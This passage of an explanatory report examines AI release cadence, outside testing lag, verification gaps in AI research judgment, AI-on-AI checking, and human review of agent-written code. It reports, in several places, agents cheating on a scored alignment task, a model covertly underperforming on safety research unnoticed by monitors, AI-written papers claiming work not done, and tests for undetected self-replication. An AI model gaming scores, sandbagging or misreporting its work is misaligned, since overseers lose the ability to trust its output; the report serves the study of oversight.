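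| Jan–Jun 2026 | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb (73); Opus 4.7, 16 Apr (70); Opus 4.8, 28 May (42); Fable 5, 9 Jun (12) | Not listed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb (93) |
| Jul–Nov 2026 | Fable 5.1, 1 Sep (84); Fable 5.2, 9 Nov (69) | GPT-6 Astra, September; GPT-6.2 Astra, 18 Nov (49 to 78) | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct (236); Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 Nov (28) |

The table omits OpenAI's releases between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between those two models is not the time between consecutive releases. OpenAI's releases were an average of 103 days apart in 2024 and 93 in 2025, and the latest interval was between seven and eleven weeks. Google's intervals range from 28 to 302 days, with no clear trend.

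Anthropic's four release intervals between February and November 2025 averaged 68 days, and the six since then averaged 58. The drop is entirely due to the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which started a new line above Opus. Without Opus 4.8, the later average is 70 days. Anthropic therefore replaced its top public model about as often in 2026 as in 2025. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast, so release intervals are a poor measure of the pace of progress.

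The time between launches depends heavily on which models are counted. Including smaller models, Anthropic launched a Claude model every 55 days in 2025 and every 35 days between late November 2025 and September 2026. The gap between whole-number generations was much longer, at 383 days from Opus 4 to Fable 5.

Google's figures depend even more on the rule for counting releases. Fortune (2026) counted four of its fast, cheaper Flash models in 106 days, an average of 35 days apart. Over the same months, Google failed to deliver Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. Its flagship line went 236 days without a new model. Previews also complicate the count, because developers could try Gemini 2.5 Pro 84 days before Google released the stable version.

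### Whether public progress has sped up

Epoch AI measured public progress by capability scores instead of launches. The best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, and the speedup began around April 2024. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete sped up by a smaller amount, 40%, in October 2024.

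More frequent releases could make public scores rise faster even if research has not sped up. Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 12 points a year. If it releases one every six months, its best public model is on average three points behind its latest work. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point, which adds 2.5 points to the public score on top of the steady improvement.

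In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI guarded against this by preparing the same data in four ways. The first used only models that set a new record on release, and the second used the mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth drew a straight line between successive records, so that progress made between two releases did not all appear on the date of the second. Epoch AI also calculated prediction errors both per release and per day, so that periods with many launches would not count for more.

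The main conclusions held in all four versions, so more frequent releases do not explain the public acceleration. The acceleration may still be narrower than it looks, because the three measures that showed it draw mostly on easily checked work in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure, based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

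### What happens before release

After a model finishes training, staff start using it, outside testers may get access, customers get access, and the model starts helping to build its successor. The term "release cadence" covers all these events, though they can happen months apart and in a different order. The time before internal use determines how much checking a company does before it exposes its own systems to the model. The time before outside testing determines how long everyone relies on the company's own claims about the model. The time before the model works on its successor matters most for human influence, because any undiscovered fault can affect the next model's code, data or grading once that work begins.

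Companies announce when they release a model but seldom give other dates, such as when training ended. METR's assessment of Anthropic included that date for three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September and Model 4 in September to October, according to The Indian Express. By 5 November, Model 2 had therefore existed for 14 to 18 weeks without appearing in any public record. Anthropic's staff were already working with the most capable internal model in October. Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR's report and may be one of the three, but readers cannot tell from METR's codenames.

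If each of the three models was finished in the middle of the period given for it, the gaps between them were about 47 and 30 days. The last two gaps between Fable releases were 84 and 69 days. The comparison is rough because the actual completion dates could be weeks away from the midpoints, and some of the three models may belong to cheaper lines. Still, release dates probably understate how often Anthropic has a new model to examine.

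Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported in July 2026 that Gemini 4 was still in pretraining and that Google planned to release models or updates almost monthly. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October. If Argon came from that run, Google finished pretraining and did all the later training and safety testing in less than 15 weeks.

### How long outside testers have had

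In the most recent documented case, METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. Anthropic probably finished two new models in that time, but METR was not certifying any particular model as safe.

Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies in a single four-week window. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic for this work, looking for ways a malicious Claude could start running copies of itself without being caught.

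The publication dates of METR's reports give some idea of how quickly the public gets an outside assessment of a given model. The table compares these dates with the models' release dates, using METR's *Evaluation reports* for 2024 and 2025.

| Model | METR's report | Days after release | Newer version already out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (automated research risk) | 8 May 2026 | 92 | Yes |
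| Claude Opus 4.6 (sabotage risk) | 12 March 2026 | 35 | No |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | No |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 April 2025 | 39 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | No |
| o1 | 31 January 2025 | 57 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 31 January 2025 | 101 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 30 October 2024 | 132 | Yes |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | No |

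Reports published on launch day show that METR had access beforehand, but not for how long, or whether OpenAI could still have changed anything in response. The two 2026 entries are reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report halfway between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The review of the automated research section came out after Opus 4.7, and METR said it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, the much stronger model that Anthropic had announced by then. As a result, the outside opinion available in May was on a model from February rather than on Anthropic's best model.

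Researchers who rely on public access can also run out of time. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and, 56 days later, began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone partway through a study of the older model would have had to start again or publish incomplete results.

One response is to stop tying assessments to launches. METR (2025) moved toward periodic assessments of whole companies, which can include models that nobody outside the company has used. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also discussed two internal models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Periodic assessment fits how companies now work, but an assessment every few months still has to cover several generations of models at once.

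### When testing takes longer than training

If a lab finished a model every six weeks, started each training run as the last one ended, and needed eight weeks to test each model, its assessments would quickly fall behind. Each new model would be finished before testing of the previous one was complete.

| Model (invented) | Training starts | Training ends | Results with enough testers | Results with one team |
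|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Week −6 | Week 0 | Week 8 | Week 8 |
| B | Week 0 | Week 6 | Week 14 | Week 16 |
| C | Week 6 | Week 12 | Week 20 | Week 24 |
| D | Week 12 | Week 18 | Week 26 | Week 32 |

When the results for A arrive in week 8, B has finished training and C is two weeks into its run. D is the first model that staff can plan from the start using those results. If A had a hidden fault and helped to write B's training data, the fault may have reached two successors before anyone knew.

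With only one testing team, the delay grows by two weeks per model. The ninth model finishes in week 48, but its test results arrive in week 72, by which time four newer models have finished. Hiring more testers would stop the delay from growing but would not bring it below eight weeks.

Real training runs overlap, which makes the problem worse. If each run took 12 weeks and one still finished every six, B, C and D would have started before the results for A arrived. But staff can often correct a model late in training, and they can begin testing early versions before the run ends. Proposed waiting periods would delay the use of a new model to build the next one. Without such measures, even if testing were cut to five weeks, one successor would still be in training before its predecessor's results came in.

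### The case for frequent small releases

Short intervals between releases may also give people more influence, because developers get more chances to fix the problems that users and testers find. When each update is small, most of what testers learned about the last version still applies, whereas a company that releases one large model a year can discover many new problems at once.

Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, about 10 points above the March version of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost eight points above the June update. Anthropic gained about seven points between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but in three steps of 0.8, 2.6 and 3.5 points. Testers of Gemini 3 Pro therefore had more new capability to examine at once than testers of each Anthropic model.

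Some releases add hardly any capability. Gemini 4 Neon became generally available eight days after Gemini 4 Carbon, but it is mainly a faster and cheaper alternative. In Google's own comparison, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Carbon scored 60 on another index and Neon scored 61. A short gap between two such similar models is weak evidence about whether people are losing control.

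The capability gained between releases is more informative than the time alone, although small gains are hard to measure. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error of about three points either way. Lewis (2026) adds in *General capability* that no existing scale guarantees that each point represents the same improvement. A model could also score no higher on an index than its predecessor and still have a new way to evade its monitors.

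Releasing models in smaller steps doesn't reduce the amount of untested capability. Suppose two labs both gain 12 points of capability a year and take eight weeks to test each model, but one releases monthly and the other twice a year. By the time either lab has results for its latest model, its research has advanced by another 1.8 points. If progress were twice as fast, the figure would be 3.7 points at both labs. Only slower progress or faster testing would reduce it.

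More frequent releases help people steer AI only if developers use them to make corrections. A company could show that it does this by publishing each version's known faults, what staff changed in response, and how the next version performed on the same tests. If most faults disappeared within a version or two, the short intervals would be helping, but if testers kept finding the same faults, the company would be releasing new versions faster than it could act on what it learned.

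Correction doesn't always require a new version. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, and restored it on 1 July. A record of corrections should include such withdrawals, the reasons for them, and what changed before access resumed.

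## Whether people can still check AI's research judgment

More time to examine a model helps only if people can recognise its wrong answers. AI research requires many judgments, such as which experiment to run next, whether a result is real and which safety method to trust. As models make more of these judgments, people's influence over the next model depends on whether they can tell the good ones from the bad.

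A verification gap exists when a model is right more often than the people checking it and they can't tell when it is wrong. A model can be more capable than its checkers without creating this gap. For example, few people could find the two prime factors of a 30-digit number by hand, but anyone with a calculator program can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

### What disagreements reveal

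Suppose a model and a human expert each answer 1,000 two-choice questions. The expert is right 80% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently.

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Model right | Expert right | Errors both make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440 | 120 | 320 | 80 |
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| 95% | 230 | 190 | 40 | 10 |
| 99% | 206 | 198 | 8 | 2 |

When a model is right 60% of the time and an expert 80%, a company should side with the expert whenever they disagree. If the model is right 99% of the time, siding with the expert would correct eight errors in 1,000 judgments but introduce 198. The check is then useless unless the expert can find out who is right, because otherwise the expert should always defer to the model. An expert who can settle every disagreement conclusively will still catch eight of the model's ten errors, but has to investigate 206 disagreements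 to find them.

A company could track the gap in three ways. It could record how often disputes are settled in the model's favour, which in this example rises from 27% to 96%. It could report the share of results that have been checked without relying on the model's own account. And it could compare how much work it takes to check a result with how much it takes to produce one, since a company in a hurry will skip the checks that take the most work. The dispute figure should be reported with the other two, because a company that seldom checks anything will have few disputes to count.

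### Answers that a calculation or proof can settle

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search but no human hints, gave the right final answer to 49.

Astra at first seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each of these cases Astra's answer matched the corrected one. The only disputed answer still judged wrong was to a problem that no model solved, and whose intended solution involves a play on the question's wording.

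Astra was therefore more accurate than the answer key, but the verification gap had not opened, because the specialists could tell who was right when they checked. They checked only because the answers differed, so nobody would have noticed if Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake.

This kind of checking is also expensive. Astra's attempts at all 50 problems cost $116, or $2.33 each. A specialist who charged $150 an hour and needed eight hours to redo one calculation would cost $1,200, about 500 times as much as one of Astra's attempts.

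*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. Of 98 model answers marked wrong, the audit traced 86 to faults in the benchmark, four to the grader and only eight to the model. Some faulty questions have no right answer, so a fault in the question doesn't always mean the model was right. But after the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%, so anyone who trusted the original answers would have badly underestimated it.

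Mathematicians can hand much of the checking to a machine. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. People then only have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one they care about.

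That leaves about 400 manuscripts for people to check by reading. One mathematician spending two days on each would need more than three years. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the total, but they are weak evidence of how many errors remain, because nobody could have read the rest in a day.

Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with a Lean proof that was originally 17.4 million lines long. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Zvi recounts in *AI #196*. At ten seconds a line, reading the original would take about 24 working years, and reading the short version about five working weeks. People can know that the theorem is true without reading either version, but to learn why it is true they have to read a proof, and in this case AI made that far more practical.

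### Research that benchmarks can score

Results in AI research can seldom be proved, but some can be measured with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude agents try to train a fault out of a small open model. The study covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

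A method's score on each benchmark was its improvement over the model's original result, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 30% overall, not the ordinary average of 50%, and a method that left any benchmark unimproved would get zero. This made it hard to do well by training for a single benchmark.

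Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues tested the value of human direction more directly by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

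People could tell that the agents' ideas worked without judging the ideas themselves, because the top method for each fault also improved the model's score on a benchmark hidden from the agents. People could not easily have reviewed all the ideas. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960, excluding training compute. An hour of human review for each of 150 methods, at the $150 an hour that the study paid its researchers, would cost $22,500.

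Other Claude models did most of the reviewing instead. One read each method's code before it ran, and another compared the code with a description that the agent had to write before seeing any results. A later scan of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, much as agents had in Epoch AI's InnovationEval. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules.

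Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten faults, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 did much of the work of shaping the stronger model's conduct, while people decided which faults counted and how to test for them.

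Those choices give people considerable influence, but only over faults they have thought of. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve, and people can't use one to detect the fault.

### Choices that depend on judgment

Anthropic has tested Claude on deciding what to try next, which researchers do many times a day. It found 129 moments in work sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. Various models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and those from Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

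These are moments at which the researcher is known to have chosen badly. In the test of 127 strong human choices that Anthropic used to check its judge, models won only about 20%. Let x be the share of all decisions at which researchers take a wrong turn. If both samples are typical and the 20% holds for Mythos Preview, its overall win rate is

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x)

which exceeds one half only if x is above 68%. Researchers at Anthropic surely choose better than that, so they would lose by always following Claude's advice. They would gain by following it only at the wrong turns. But the judge could recognise those because it knew the ending, and a researcher in the middle of a project does not.

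Choices between whole research proposals are harder to check, since it may take months to learn whether a project was worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used agreement with experts as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments that a researcher felt strongly about. The final test keeps only 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. On these pairs, other researchers agreed with that researcher an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60%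 of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and no other model did clearly better than guessing.

On this evidence people still judge safety proposals better than models do. The trouble is that TASTE could not easily show a model overtaking them. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each researcher finds it with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

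a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgment would therefore match the researchers only 87% of the time, and a model that shared their mistakes could score higher. For the first impressions, with 53% agreement, each researcher is right only about 62% of the time. A second expert's quick opinion is thus a poor check on an ordinary research proposal, whether a person or a model recommends it.

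Some of the models' errors look easy to fix. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had two and a half hours for 15 proposals, or ten minutes each, including discussion, which supports the objection.

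Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, scores decline from one generation to the next once the test removes a shortcut, especially for OpenAI's models. A model with no insight would score about 50%, so a score reliably below that would mean that the model consistently prefers what the researchers reject. On 92 pairs, luck could explain a score as low as about 40%. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research. They may also be getting worse at this kind of judgment, or better at it in a way the researchers do not recognise. A test that measures agreement with the researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

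AI's research proposals can also be compared with what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers people in the field published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions people pursued but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest behind human work on their chances of success. AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst, which is some evidence against the view that AI sees opportunities people miss. However, the reviewers were predicting success without seeing results.

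By contrast, the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues beat the best ideas of experienced researchers when results had a score. Together these cases suggest that human checking keeps up where people can score or prove success, and is weakest where quality is a matter of opinion. People can use a score to verify a result without having the skill that produced it, but judging an untested proposal takes much the same skill as writing one. Developers can also train models directly on tasks with scores, so models have tended to overtake people first where checking is easiest. This order has been fortunate, but it may not last if models' judgment improves along with their general ability, as Anthropic thinks it might.

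Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research by AI could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then train a successor, wrongly believing they had made it safe. This could happen without any model sabotaging the work, so detecting sabotage would not be enough to prevent it.

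For now, specialists still notice many poor judgments. Experts who worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology tasks found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating minor variations on existing work as new, according to the developer's documentation, quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

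### Using AI to check AI

If models can do research faster than people can check it, perhaps other models can check it. Models already do some of this checking well. Astra's answers helped physicists find mistakes in their own solutions, and the monitors in the study by Chen and colleagues read more code than the study's human researchers could have.

A test at Carnegie Mellon University shows that an AI checker can catch false claims in research papers but is less dependable at judging their scientific quality. Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged the results, according to Inc. Russia. It found that 114 of the 135 papers failed a check of research integrity, mostly because they described work that the system that wrote them had not done. Some gave figures that contradicted that system's own logs. A model can find such faults by comparing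 a paper with the records. Human scientists agreed with Astra about the direction of the research in every case, but about its scientific quality in only about two thirds. Astra also judged its own 15 papers and passed 11, more than it passed for any other system. Its papers may well have been the most honest, but only a different judge could confirm that.

An AI checker's strictness also depends on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught 5% of the unsound proposals. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 56%, but the model then also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. Someone has to decide how many sound proposals to lose in order to stop unsound ones, and that decision also affects the next generation of AI.

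A more serious problem is that an AI checker may share the weaknesses of the model it checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are wrong. A checker that normally catches 80% of errors would miss ten. But if 25 of the errors come from a blind spot that both models have, the checker misses all of those and five of the other 25, for a total of 30. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and their monitors. Models from another company might share fewer blind spots, though companies train their models on much of the same public text.

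People also can't assume that a model will try equally hard at every kind of work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra achieved less on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities work, and OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour, as Zvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

Proof checkers avoid these problems because they apply fixed rules instead of making judgments. AI can widen their use by translating more arguments into formal proofs, but nobody can formally prove that a research direction is promising.

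Companies could still check some research judgments against known results. Their archives contain thousands of finished but unpublished experiments. A company could describe a sample of these to its researchers and to a model that had not seen the results, and ask both to predict which had worked. It would learn whether the model now had better judgment than its researchers, and whether the researchers could tell which of the model's predictions were wrong. The archive would be less useful for testing judgment about ideas unlike anything the company has tried, and it would contain no results for projects that managers turned down.

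## Whether the staff responsible understand what was built

Besides difficult research judgments, people have to check the large amount of ordinary code and the many experiments that agents produce. An expert could understand this work but may never read it. Bodkin and colleagues think its volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot follow.

Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam, an early developer of the proof checker Lean who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

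In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that its staff would stop writing code once Claude's was as good as theirs, and that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep up. It thought Claude's code was already about as good, though not all its staff agreed. In July, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a list of steps in how organisations adopt AI. He put Anthropic at the third, where automated reviewers check the work and people deal with exceptions. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step requires anyone to check that people understand the result.

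### Human review in open-source AI projects

No frontier lab publishes figures on how well its staff understand agents' work, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public GitHub projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed signs of AI authorship. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

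The table covers changes that the projects accepted. It gives the share that someone other than the author reviewed, and the number of comments human reviewers left per thousand lines of code they reviewed.

| Accepted changes | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
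| Signs of AI | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The high-volume accounts are 42 users who each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation. Their share of all accepted changes rose from 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues identified them by volume alone, so some may be submitting routine updates that need little review. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so much of the drop to 20% comes from newer projects. The gap between changes with and without signs of AI also disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes.

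The fall in comments per line is partly due to larger changes. The monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, which gave reviewers 65% more code to understand in each change. Comments per change fell less, from about 1.4 to 1.1.

Even this is only indirect evidence of understanding. A reviewer can read carefully and leave no comments, and automated reviewers may now raise points that people used to raise. Line counts also include software-generated files. Open-source contributors work under different conditions from the staff of a frontier lab, where agents write most of the code and outsiders cannot count the review comments.

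### Twice the output and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal data to follow 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted changes per engineer. The average developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI after allowing for company-wide trends.

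The company's number of changes rose 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 changes before the target, there were 310 afterwards. On that scale, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

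Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. He and colleagues also found no sign that AI-written changes needed unusually many follow-up fixes. This complicates the worry about unread code. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, such a large drop in human review should have led to more reverts. The automated reviewers may have caught those faults instead, or the human reviewers may not have been catching many.

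But reverts count only the faults that someone notices and chooses to undo. He and colleagues consider their results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but cannot rule out slower problems such as code that is hard to maintain. The company sells software that businesses use to support their customers, who are likely to complain when it breaks, whereas a grading error that made a successor model slightly more deceptive might produce no complaint and no revert. The study weakens the claim that unread code is bad, but does not show whether engineers could still trace a serious fault in code they had never read.

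### Skills that people do not acquire

People learn to trace faults partly by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects this learning. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

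The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think resolving those errors taught people how the library worked.

Scores differed widely with how participants used the assistant. Four had it write all the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes on average and scored 86%. A manager who saw only the finished code could not tell which of these developers understood it. The groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked questions may already have been better learners.

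Yao (2026) makes a similar point in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, using records of 10,419 competitive programmers to argue that two people can produce equally good work with AI and have very different skills. The results suggest that supervised contests without AI select people who used AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

Shen and Tamkin's trial lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. It measured people failing to learn something new rather than experts losing skills they already had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies repeatedly find unaided ability flat or reduced after AI assistance, but does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. AI can also extend what people know. In Choudhuri's survey of 331 Microsoft developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*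 (2026), 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. However skilled engineers are, they still need to have looked at the code to be able to explain it.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, try to define how much people need to know. They propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding with which someone can still oversee AI in a particular role. It has three parts:

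- testing an AI's output for errors instead of judging whether it sounds plausible
- reconstructing the reasoning behind it under time pressure
- recognising when to stop and pass the problem to someone else

Strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. A person below the threshold can still click "approve", but the approval no longer provides oversight.

Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often fails suddenly. During routine work, AI makes up for what people don't know, so performance looks stable until something unusual happens and nobody can work out why. This would explain how reverts could stay flat while understanding declined. But it means that good routine results can't count against the theory, so someone has to test understanding directly. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest tests without AI, such as diagnosing a planted bug. They don't quantify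 the threshold for failure, and they argue that the collapse is sudden without having measured it.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into an audit procedure with consequences. Auditors, preferably outsiders who spend months inside the company, select a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. The contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for all of it, however much AI did.

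The auditors study the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what it built, why it chose that design and how the result can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. The required depth varies by subject.

| Level of understanding | What it covers | What the team must show |
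|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, behaviour of the code, and how the team did the work | Thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good knowledge and evidence of proper care |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

Someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of its contribution, though no single person has to know everything. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the team stops developing that contribution and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. Work resumes once the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company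 must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Widespread failures also require changes to the company's safety framework.

In the paper's invented example of such an audit, a team has built a tool that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the tool excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague discovers that the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best. The team fails the audit, even though a person had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed.

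In a second invented example, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, repeats the test and reports only the second run. The engineer cannot justify leaving out the first run, but can explain what happened and why the team moved on, so the team passes. A team can therefore pass even if its research is unsound. But the audit tests understanding, unlike Anthropic's index of the work that Claude "leads".

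### Rehearsal, rare failures and familiar tools

A team could study its code just before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and records from the time of the work to expose this. They would also bar managers from punishing individuals for a poor result, which gives staff less reason to cheat. But a failed audit still stops the team's release, so staff remain under pressure to pass. Written records are weak evidence because an agent can produce a convincing design rationale in seconds.

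The meeting needs close supervision. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and in the second around 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Rehearsing without AI is less harmful, because a team that studies its code does end up understanding it, but the audit would then overstate how well the company understands its other work.

Audits of a small sample can also miss rare failures. If a share f of contributions would fail and auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

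1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Even if all 17 audits were passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. These figures assume that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. If audits detected it only half the time, the 99% chance with 17 audits would fall to 90%.

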